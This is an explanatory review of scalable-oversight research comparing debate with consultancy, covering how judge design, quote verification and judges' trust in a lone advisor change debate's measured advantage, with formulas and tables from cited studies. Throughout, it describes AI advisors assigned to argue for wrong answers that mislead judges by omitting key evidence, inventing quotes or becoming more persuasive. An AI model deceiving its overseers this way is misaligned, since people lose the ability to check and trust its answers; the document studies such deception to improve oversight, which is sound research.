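# How judge design changes the measured advantage of debate over consultancy

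## What do debate and consultancy experiments compare, and what gap do they report?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisor cannot check unaided. Much of today's training relies on people approving or rejecting what a model produces, and their approval becomes less useful when they cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot reliably reward the model for getting it right. The only helper who knows enough may be another AI system, which deserves no more trust than the first.

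Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than either picks one. They hypothesized that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a system trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested debate by comparing it with consultancy, in which one advisor, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Some experiments use people as judges and others use language models. Judges usually score higher with debate, though the gap has ranged from zero to more than twenty percentage points.

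### One question in two formats

The usual form of both formats comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran both at New York University with human advisors, mostly from the university's debate team. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They kept only hard questions, which most people had got wrong when given 45 seconds to look at the story but every reader had got right when given unlimited time. They then cut the options to two: the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor.

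The advisors read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they choose to quote. Because the plot is invented, general knowledge helps the judge little, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. This setup, called a hidden-information task, imitates the knowledge gap between a person and a much stronger AI system, but the experimenters know the right answer.

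One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy called Pashkov, and one question is why he sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer, A, is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. The other answer, B, is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate on this question, the judge began at 50% for each answer. Two debaters, each defending one answer, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns in that order. On each turn, the judge could question either debater, gave new probabilities and chose whether to stop. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and the interface highlighted genuine quotations so the judge knew they were exact. Debater B had a strong quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans "We favor any disturbance close to the United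 States", and after the opening statements the judge gave B's answer a 70% probability. Debater A later quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops an invoice taken from the Cubans on the front seat of a stolen car, and B did not contest it. After three rounds, the judge gave A's answer a 99% probability.

In the consultancy on the same question, a single consultant was randomly assigned to argue for B. The judge again saw both answers and could ask questions. The consultant returned several times to the line about disturbances. When the judge asked what a defender of A would point to, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but called it a tough sell. The planted invoice never came up. The judge stopped after eleven rounds, suspecting that some evidence was missing, and gave a 60% probability to B, the wrong answer.

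Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they make a good contrast, so the examples illustrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates. The error analysis is better evidence of its frequency. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

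In this standard design, assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they hand over the wrong one. Part of the reason is bookkeeping. A debate always has one advisor on each side, so a judge who learns nothing from it has an even chance of being right. A consultant who is right half the time leaves the judge at the same starting point. The consultancy score is then an average:

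C = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

A judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%.

The other part concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's approval of its outputs. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of this, in which a single expert, sometimes deliberately dishonest, argues unopposed. They acknowledged that a model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time. This matters for every result below, because a baseline designed as a worst case is easier to beat than ordinary practice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that forcing a consultant to defend an answer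 it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. Gentler versions include open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and double consultancy, where the judge reads two consultants who never see each other's arguments.

Two advisors can also write more than one, which would favour debate simply by giving the judge more text. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the lone consultant's limits, to 1,500 characters a turn with 500 of quotation. This equalised the maximum text per round, but human consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for human debates, and consultants quoted slightly more per round. Consultancy judges did worse despite seeing 5.8% of the average story, compared with 3.5% for debate judges, so a shortage of text cannot explain the gap.

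The scoring rule penalized those extra rounds. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1. Human debates averaged −0.89 and human consultancies −1.24, so the consultancy judges would have scored higher on average by stopping at once with 50% on each answer.

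### The reported gaps

The debate advantage is the judge's score under debate minus their score under consultancy on the same questions (D − C), normally in percentage points of accuracy. The earliest experiments on QuALITY could not measure it because they had no consultancy condition. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the passage. Some workers also saw selected snippets, and some saw the snippets plus a written argument for each answer. The snippets helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and again found no benefit. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges were right 72.8% of the time with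 the opening arguments and 74.8% without them.

These null results conflict with the later positive ones less than the titles suggest. In the earlier experiments, judges could not question the debaters, but they could skim the story themselves, so the arguments may have added little. Michael and colleagues changed both conditions and also let debates continue, so that a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Because they made all three changes at once, their results cannot show which one mattered.

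Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the story hidden from the judge but replaced the human advisors with language models. Every session ran for three rounds with at most 900 words of transcript, which allowed 300 words per argument for a consultant and 150 for a debater. They ran each consultancy once for each answer, so the consultant argued for the correct answer exactly half the time. In the headline comparison, the advisors were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that drafted sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one a preference model rated most persuasive. Human judges either questioned the advisors themselves (interactive) or read a finished transcript (static). In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had already asked the questions on their behalf. Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive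 debate, and in a separate test extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate in debate. So neither questioning nor length seems to be the main reason debate helped here but not in the earlier experiments, and the hidden story is a more likely one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, extended the comparison beyond reading comprehension. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the judge could not see the source text. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, were visible-information tasks, in which the judge saw everything the advisors saw and any disadvantage was in reasoning about it. The advisors were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were that model and three weaker ones, except on the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge.

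| Study | Advisors | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | +10 | p = 0.04; 154 debates, 96 consultancies |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | −2 | No significant difference; 87 debates, 76 consultancies |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | +10 | p = 0.001 (static), 0.048 (interactive) |
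| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | +22 | Also found on a larger set of 400 questions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four language models | – | – | Debate ahead across all nine tasks | 128 questions per task |

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the figures don't describe current models. They are still useful for showing what the designs can and cannot establish.

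The first row is the weakest of the positive results. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the 95% confidence interval around a ten-point gap runs from roughly zero to twenty points. Michael and colleagues also began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy format until June, and the pool of participants changed in between. When regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice at debate but were still learning consultancy, which could have lowered the consultancy score. In a statistical model that allows for differences between individual judges, the gap is just significant (p = 0.0487), but the model cannot correct for the difference in practice.

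With GPT-4 advisors and the same pool of human judges, there was no gap between debate and consultancy. The transcripts suggest this was because GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human advisors did, often repeated quotes, and argued poorly for wrong answers. Debate can outperform consultancy only if consultants can mislead judges and opposing debaters can expose the deception, and GPT-4, as prompted in 2023, did neither well.

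Comparing both methods with direct answering, where the judge has no advisor, shows whether they help the judge at all. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, people answering alone scored 60% and the model judge scored 48%. Debate added 28 points for both, while consultancy added 18 for people and 6 for the model. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering on hidden-information tasks for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text-only visible-information tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B less accurate than when they answered alone. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge, if consultancy makes the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues made the same point and said consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has an even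 chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

Later studies have mostly found a gap of similar size. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained their advisors instead of only prompting them. Judge accuracy was 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with ordinary consultancy on easier questions, and 65.7% and 56.7% on harder ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, and accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

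*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence and reports human and model judges separately. Claude Opus 4.5 was the advisor on little-known scientific and technological topics. People ended at 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a gap of about nine points. They had started at 41.3% and 51.3% respectively, so the gap in improvement was about nineteen points, and the reported advantage depends on which of these measures a study uses. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged without any induced prior belief, it started near 85% in both conditions and ended at 79.0% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, with no significant lead for debate.

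### When a judge's set-up biases the comparison

Khan and colleagues had to make several choices about the judge before they could measure anything. They supplied quote verification, an automatic check on whether a quotation appears in the source text, and instructed the judge to trust only quotes that passed. Their model judges showed position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the transcript, so they ran each model judgment twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Model judges also favoured longer arguments, so they set strict word limits. They also chose which model would judge and revised its prompt. Experimenters don't set a judge's readiness to believe a lone advisor in the same way, but it varies between judges and can change the consultancy score a lot.

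Each of these choices can raise or lower accuracy without favouring either format. A choice biases the comparison only if it moves debate and consultancy by different amounts. Write D₀ and C₀ for the two scores with the choice switched off, and D₁ and C₁ for the scores with it on. The effect on the debate advantage is a difference of differences:

(D₁ − C₁) − (D₀ − C₀)

Suppose that judges in a hypothetical experiment score 70% under debate and 60% under consultancy without some aid, and 80% and 66% with it. The aid raises the debate score by 10 points, but it also raises the consultancy score by 6, so debate's advantage grows by only 4 points, from 10 to 14. If the consultancy score had also risen by 10 points, to 70%, the aid would still be well worth having, but debate's advantage would not have changed.

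Subtracting percentages can mislead near the top of the scale. An aid that multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.56 in both formats raises a consultancy score of 60% to 70%, but a debate score of 85% only to 90%. The aid seems to help consultancy by five percentage points more, although it improves the odds equally. When debate accuracy starts high, as it did with human judges, the odds are worth checking too.

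Noise is the larger practical problem. The ten-point gap that Michael and colleagues found between human debate and human consultancy has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two such gaps, measured with four separate groups of that size, has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a real shift of ten points could easily go unnoticed. Showing both versions of the judge the same transcripts removes much of that noise. This works only if the judge reads a finished transcript, because a judge who asks questions changes what the advisors write.

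The results of Khan and colleagues allow a first use of the test, where the design choice is whether the judge is a human or a model. When a model replaces human judges, accuracy falls from 88% to 76% in debate and from 78% to 54% in consultancy. Debate's advantage therefore grows from 10 points to 22, a difference of differences of 12, so more than half of the gap found with the model judge is absent when people judge advisors of the same kind. The advantage also grows when measured in odds, though less dramatically. Debate multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by 2.1 relative to consultancy with human judges, and by 2.7 with the model judge.

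## Does verifying quotes help debate more than consultancy?

In all the hidden-story experiments that found an advantage for debate, the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones. Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each included an automatic check, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also used verified quotes. Outside an experiment, someone who can't read a source usually has to take an advisor's word for what it contains. If the check helps debate more than consultancy, some of debate's lead depends on it. There are good reasons to expect that it does, and the judges' mistakes are consistent with this, but the experiments don't measure the size of the effect.

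### How the check works

Khan and colleagues verified quotes with a simple text search. An advisor puts tags around anything it presents as a direct quote. The program strips the punctuation from the quote and the story, converts both to lower case, and marks the quote as verified if it finds an exact match in the story, or unverified if it doesn't. It doesn't check untagged quotes, which also count as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges saw the labels as text, with an instruction to trust only verified quotes.

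Kenton and colleagues used almost the same check, but asked models for "passages" because they often took "quote" to mean something a character had said. Michael and colleagues' interface for human advisors also listed the quotations beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge piece the plot together.

The check covers only wording. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that Marsh had sold the map." An advisor could quote "Marsh had sold the map" and the program would mark it as verified. Since the program ignores punctuation, a character's question could also pass as a statement. But if an honest advisor gets one word wrong, the program won't verify the quote.

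The tool also influences what advisors write. Khan and colleagues warned their debaters that a fact checker would mark inaccurate quotes and that unverified quotes would count against them. The program also labelled the quotes before the preference model chose among an advisor's drafts, so the labels could affect its choice. GPT-4-Turbo, the advisor in the headline comparison, mostly produced genuine quotes, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 invented more. Judges in that comparison therefore saw few invented quotes, and the tool probably helped them mainly by letting them treat verified quotes as facts.

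### Why a genuine quote can still mislead

Verifying a quote confirms that it appears in the story, but the advisor may have left out a more important one. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because its long stories contain many passages that make the best wrong answer look right. A consultant defending that answer can quote those passages without inventing anything, and the judge can't tell whether it left out contrary evidence. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and has a strong incentive to quote the missing passage.

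Without the tool, the opponent would be much less useful. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence because, without it, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. The honest debater could object, but the judge would then have two confident accounts and no way to choose between them. In the debate about "The Cool War", the sentence about the planted invoice was so damaging because the judge knew it was in the story.

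One could also argue that verification should help consultancy more. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can already point out an invented quote, whereas a consultant has no opponent to do so. But the opponent's objection helps only if the judge believes it, and a dishonest debater can just as easily deny a genuine quote.

A simple model shows when verification would favour debate. Assume that without it, skilled liars leave the judge guessing, so both formats score 50%. With verification, let q be the share of questions on which genuine quotes can make the wrong answer look convincing. Let f be the share of those questions on which the honest debater finds the passage that settles the matter. Assume also that the judge believes any consultant with convincing quotes, and guesses when a debate remains unsettled. Then:

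C = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

D = (1 − q) + q × [f + ½(1 − f)] = 1 − q(1 − f)/2

D − C = qf/2

Verification raises both scores, but it raises the debate score by qf/2 more than the consultancy score. This extra benefit disappears if genuine quotes can never make a wrong answer convincing (q = 0) or if honest debaters never find the decisive passage (f = 0).

Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, gives a rough idea of these quantities. Fleming reran the code from Khan and colleagues on 40 questions, using GPT-4 Turbo in every role and not selecting among drafts. The judge was right in 39 of 40 cases when the consultant defended the correct answer, 13 of 40 when it defended the wrong one, and 33 of 40 debates. Fleming reports an average consultancy accuracy of 57.5%, but these counts average 65%, which makes debate's advantage 17.5 points rather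 than 25.

In the model, those results correspond to a q of about two thirds and an f of about one half, meaning that wrong consultants could make a convincing case on about two thirds of the questions and an honest opponent led the judge to the right answer on about half of those. Forty questions are too few for precise estimates, and the replication had no condition without the tool. The assumption that judges would be guessing without it is also too pessimistic when advisors lie badly, as GPT-4 did in the experiments of Michael and colleagues. If a judge can spot a bad lie unaided, verification adds less in either format.

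### What judges were missing when they got it wrong

Michael and colleagues (with human advisors) and Khan and colleagues (with GPT-4-Turbo advisors) read the human-judged sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one session. The most common cause was always that the judge had not seen important evidence. The last column below is the share of wrong verdicts with that cause multiplied by the overall error rate.

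| Study | Format | Error rate | Most common cause | Share of errors | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Consultancy | 26% | Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 14% |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate | 16% | Honest debater did not present important evidence | 46% | 7% |
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy | 22% | Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | 16% |
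| Khan and colleagues | Debate | 12% | Honest debater chose quotes poorly | 67% | 8% |

In both studies, errors involving missing evidence were about twice as common in consultancy as in debate. If those verdicts had all been correct, the error rates in the study by Khan and colleagues would have been about 6% for consultancy and 4% for debate, shrinking the gap from ten points to two. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the same change would have shrunk the gap from ten points to about four.

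These figures overstate the effect because some sessions had other faults that could have led to a wrong verdict anyway. The study with human advisors also had only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format. Still, the figures support the idea that an opponent helps mainly by supplying what a consultant leaves out. Fabrication rarely contributed to errors. Khan and colleagues found that an honest advisor's use of unverified quotes contributed to 3% of consultancy errors and no debate errors.

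More capable advisors may also affect the two kinds of missing evidence differently. Michael and colleagues expect a more skilled consultant to hide evidence better and a more skilled honest debater to overlook less of it. If so, verified quotes would become less useful in consultancy and more useful in debate. They add that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the prediction needs testing.

Although the human consultants in the experiments of Michael and colleagues quoted more per round than the debaters, each round told the judge less. The researchers measured this by comparing the probability on the correct answer at the start and at the end:

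information per round = log₂(final probability ÷ opening probability) ÷ number of rounds

Debates gave the judge 0.09 bits per round and consultancies 0.01. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because the judge has little other reason to believe them. A debater's claim, by contrast, becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it, even without a supporting quote. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from claims the tool never checked.

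Relying on quotes can also work against debate. Khan and colleagues found that 26% of debate errors involved a correct answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, compared with 5% of consultancy errors. These cases made up about 3% of all debates and 1% of all consultancies. When the right answer depends on an inference from the whole story, the honest debater may have no single sentence to quote, while the opponent may have several that seem to support the wrong answer.

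### What happens without the quotes?

To test how much quotes contribute, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy in three versions, in which advisors could submit only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both judge and advisor.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotes together. Advisors defending the wrong answer found it easier to lie when they didn't have to quote. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, which suggests that the advisors' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still used both in their main experiments because human readers find that format more natural. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes to decide.

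So quotes help in both formats, but that doesn't settle whether they help debate more. Khan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as common to both and don't discuss which lost more. The model judge's headline scores, 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy, do put a limit on the answer. A consultancy score can fall below 50% only if the judge believes wrong consultants more often than right ones. Unless that happens, taking the quotes away can cost consultancy at most 4 points, and the effect of quotes on debate's advantage is:

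(76 − D₀) − (54 − C₀) ≥ (76 − D₀) − 4

Here D₀ and C₀ are the scores with arguments alone. If the debate score falls below 72% without quotes, the quotes must have widened the gap. Measured in odds, the threshold is about 73%. Without quotes, the judge has no reliable evidence about the hidden story and could easily lose more than four points, so with this judge the gap probably shrinks without them.

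That would be partly because the consultancy score was already so low that it could lose only four points before reaching 50%. It could lose more if wrong consultants became more convincing than right ones, which is possible, since Khan and colleagues found that selecting persuasive drafts helped wrong consultants more than right ones. The same reasoning barely applies to human judges, who scored 78% in consultancy and could have lost up to 28 points before reaching 50%.

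Allowing only quotes, without explanation, could also reduce debate's advantage for a similar reason. Judge accuracy starts at 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate, so consultancy has more room to improve. If being unable to explain quotes hurts a consultant arguing for the wrong answer more than it hurts a debater doing the same, the gap will narrow even though the judge becomes more accurate in both formats.

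The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because limiting advisors to arguments removes both the quoted passages and the labels showing that they are genuine. Isolating that effect would require showing judges the same quotes with and without labels, in both debate and consultancy.

### When the judge ignores the labels

Khan and colleagues came close to such a test while revising the judge's prompt. In debates on 150 questions, they either removed the quote tags from one debater's quotes or changed "verified" to "unverified", without changing the words of the quotes. With an early version of the prompt, these changes made little difference to accuracy, whichever debater they affected. The judge found unverified quotes just as convincing as verified ones.

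The researchers then explained the quote system more explicitly and added advice about it to the part of the prompt where the judge thinks before deciding. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong debater's quotes were unverified and low when the right debater's quotes were unverified. A verification tool can therefore have no effect on the verdict, so an experiment that uses one should also show that the judge takes its results into account. Khan and colleagues observed that, even with better prompts, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to.

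The low scores also show that it is risky for a judge to follow the labels closely. The debater defending the correct answer still quoted accurately, but the altered labels led the judge to the wrong answer. In normal use, an honest advisor who makes a small copying error could cause a similar mistake.

This test used only debates, and the results might differ for consultancy. When both debaters quote accurately, the labels support both sides equally and the judge has to compare what the quotes say, whereas a consultant who quotes accurately has every label in its favor, whether or not its answer is right. A prompt that makes the judge value verified quotes more highly could therefore make a careful but dishonest consultant more convincing. Better use of the tool would then widen debate's advantage partly by lowering the consultancy score. Repeating the test on consultancy transcripts would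 show whether this happens.

### Does debate still win when there is nothing to quote?

Kenton and colleagues object to relying so heavily on quotes. They take the high accuracy with quotes alone as a sign that verification contributes more to the results on QuALITY than argument does. Extra rounds also didn't make model judges more accurate in debates about the stories, so the debaters may have gained little from rebutting each other. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that people supervising a much more capable system would be able to verify quotes, since the system might present a long calculation or a new scientific theory with no source text to check.

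The first part of this criticism slightly overstates the result, because the experiment compared quotes with arguments, not verified quotes with unverified ones. Weak arguments also would not make the opponent unnecessary. When debaters can submit only quotes, two people or models with opposing aims still choose them, so the judge still sees passages that a lone consultant would have left out. The criticism therefore weakens the idea that judges learn from the advisors' reasoning more than the idea that they benefit from hearing both sides. The doubt about whether such a tool would exist in practice is harder to answer.

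The best evidence that debate can have an advantage over consultancy without quote verification comes from Kenton and colleagues. Five of their text-only tasks had no source article, and the prompts didn't mention quotes. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy on these tasks.

But these were visible-information tasks, so if a debater pointed to a mistake in a calculation, the judge could check that line. We can't infer from this result what would happen if the source stayed hidden and the quotes were no longer reliable, which is when verification should matter most.

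A judge that can check a claim may still check it badly. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were about logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common false answers. Six of those errors arose from ambiguous questions, and only one required verified outside information to avoid. A fact-checking tool would therefore have prevented few of the 24 mistakes.

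Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, for two of their tasks. In one of them, the advisors could also read and quote an expert's explanation that the judge could not see. The explanation gave the advisors a much better understanding of the correct answer as well as a source to quote, so a difference between the two tasks could come from that understanding instead of from the verified quotes.

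More recent work on code and logic also finds an advantage for debate, even though no story is hidden from the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which used 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, debate beat consultancy by about 16, 14 and 14 macro-F1 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, with essentially no difference for the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the accuracy figures from QuALITY. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising whether the proposed answer was right. This fits the idea that an opponent has to contribute something the judge would otherwise miss, such as a passage in a story or an error in a program.

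Elasky and Nakasako reached a less favourable conclusion about the advisors' arguments. On coding and reasoning tasks, they showed the judge only the proposed answers, with all of the advisors' arguments removed. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition, and on one coding benchmark it was significantly higher than in either form of debate (p < 0.001). The judge benefited from seeing a stronger model's answers, but not from the discussion of them. As in the quotes-only experiment, the judge did at least as well with material it could examine directly as it did when advisors added commentary. Debate could still have an advantage over consultancy, even if both are worse than showing the answers alone.

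Most practical uses would fall between fully checking every quote and checking none. Khan and colleagues suggest that mathematical debates might need simulators and that debates about physics could refer to experiments. Michael and colleagues propose running disputed computer code and linking to web sources. These checks can be slow or expensive, so a judge may be able to run only a few.

When judges can check only a few claims, debate could have an advantage because an honest opponent can tell the judge which claim is most worth checking, while a dishonest consultant would steer the judge away from it. But checks can also mislead a judge, who may confirm a true but irrelevant claim and then start to trust everything else the same advisor says. A checker that answers "no" whenever a source doesn't mention something can also make an honest debater look dishonest. To test whether limited verification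 favours debate, an experiment would have to give judges the same small number of checks in both formats and compare how much each format's score changes.

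## How much of the gap comes from judges who trust a lone advisor?

A judge's tendency to believe advisors doesn't help in a debate, because the two advisors contradict each other. In consultancy, the judge hears only one advisor, who is wrong half the time, so trust can lower the consultancy score without affecting the debate score. With human judges, trust seems to explain only about two points of the roughly ten-point gap. With a model judge, it may explain more than half of the gap, though the evidence comes from only 40 questions.

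### What trust does to the score

Let h be how often the judge agrees with a consultant who is right, and d how often the judge agrees with one who is wrong. Accuracy with wrong consultants is then 1 − d, so the score in assigned consultancy is:

C = ½h + ½(1 − d) = ½ + ½(h − d)

A judge who agrees with right consultants 90% of the time (h = 0.9) and wrong ones 40% of the time (d = 0.4) scores 75%. A more suspicious judge with h = 0.7 and d = 0.2 also scores 75%. Judges who always agree and judges who never agree both score 50%. Raising trust in right and wrong consultants by the same amount doesn't change the score, which falls only when the difference between h and d shrinks.

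A very trusting judge can't avoid that, because h cannot rise above 1. Let t be the judge's overall rate of agreement, (h + d)/2. Once t exceeds one half, the best possible score is:

C ≤ 1½ − t

A judge who agrees with 90% of consultants can score at most 60%, even if every consultant the judge rejects is wrong.

The model judge used by Khan and colleagues scored 54% in consultancy, which implies that h − d was only 0.08. Their human judges scored 78%, which implies a difference of 0.56. But a model could score 54% with very different levels of trust. With h = 0.54 and d = 0.46, it would learn almost nothing from the consultants. With h = 0.98 and d = 0.90, it would believe nearly everyone, but it would still reject wrong consultants five times as often as right ones. Becoming harder to convince could improve its accuracy only in the second case.

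### How often judges believed wrong consultants

Michael and colleagues report judge accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, so d was 0.40. If half the consultants were honest, h must have been about 0.88, since overall accuracy was 74%.

The pattern was different when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, so d was 0.13 and h was 0.74. Judges agreed with about 64% of human consultants but 44% of GPT-4 consultants. This greater suspicion lowered their agreement with right consultants by 14 points and with wrong ones by 27 points, which is why GPT-4 consultancy had the higher score.

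Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave the judge a strong reason to choose the other answer. When GPT-4 was honest, the judge found no clear lie but could not rule one out. Each of these percentages comes from only about 40 to 50 consultancies, and the rise in h − d from 0.48 to 0.61 could easily be due to chance.

To estimate how much accuracy judges lose by trusting a consultant, we have to separate their willingness to believe from their ability to tell right consultants from wrong ones. We can do this roughly with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that each consultant gives the judge an impression of how believable the case is, that right consultants make a better impression on average, and that the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The judge agrees whenever the impression passes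 a threshold, which is lower for a more trusting judge.

When half the consultants are wrong, the best threshold lies midway between the centres of the two curves. A judge who used it would score:

C* = Φ(½[z(h) − z(d)])

Here Φ converts a position on a standard bell curve into the share of cases below it, and z does the reverse. For the human consultants, z(0.88) is 1.17 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Half the difference is 0.71, which gives a score of 76%. By this estimate, trusting too readily lowers the score by two points, from 76% to 74%. The other eight points of the gap, between 76% and the debate score of 84%, would remain no matter how suspicious the judge became.

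The table shows the same calculation for every experiment with a usable split. The row on COVID-19 claims uses the session counts in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The consultancy score in that row is 61%, slightly above the reported 60.0%, because just over half of the paper's consultants were wrong.

| Consultant | Judge | h | d | Consultancy | Consultancy with the best threshold | Debate |
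|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 0.88 | 0.40 | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 0.74 | 0.13 | 80% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4o (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | People | 0.84 | 0.63 | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Fleming) | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.68 | 65% | 77% | 83% |

In both experiments where people did better with debate, a better threshold would have recovered only about two points. Most of the gap came from the judges' difficulty telling right consultants from wrong ones. That makes sense if the main problem is evidence the consultant leaves out.

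In Fleming's replication, by contrast, a better threshold would have recovered about 12 of the 17.5 points. The model judge accepted so many wrong consultants' answers that it had plenty of room to be stricter. The estimate is fragile, though. It would fall to 9 points if the judge had rejected just one more consultant who was right. It also depends on the assumption about the bell curves, which nobody has tested for these judges.

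The error analysis by Khan and colleagues gives a similar answer for human judges. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, or about 3% of all consultancies, the judge sided with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. If those judges had decided correctly, the consultancy score would have risen from 78% to about 81%, and debate's lead would have shrunk from ten points to about seven.

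Khan and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 21 human judges varied a great deal when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but about as little as in debate when the consultant argued for the right one. An experiment with only a few judges could therefore report a large or small debate advantage depending on which judges it recruited.

### What happens as consultants become more persuasive

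Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by giving the preference model more drafts to choose from. As the number of drafts rose, judges agreed with consultants more often, but their accuracy fell because agreement with wrong consultants rose more than agreement with right ones. The same method applied to debaters raised judge accuracy. Greater persuasiveness therefore widened the gap by raising accuracy in debate and lowering it in consultancy.

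The researchers' explanation is that their models already argued well for correct answers, because of how developers had trained them, but badly for wrong ones. Consultants arguing for wrong answers therefore had more room to improve from choosing among drafts. In the formula, h was already high and d was not.

Some of this decline is unavoidable. Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the consultant's win rate, which is the same quantity as t, and fitted a line that included an added point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy, the result for any judge who always agrees. A consultant who wins nearly every time will push accuracy towards 50%, whether it deceives skilfully or the judge agrees with everyone. Wrong consultants gained more than right ones, which is more informative because it wasn't inevitable.

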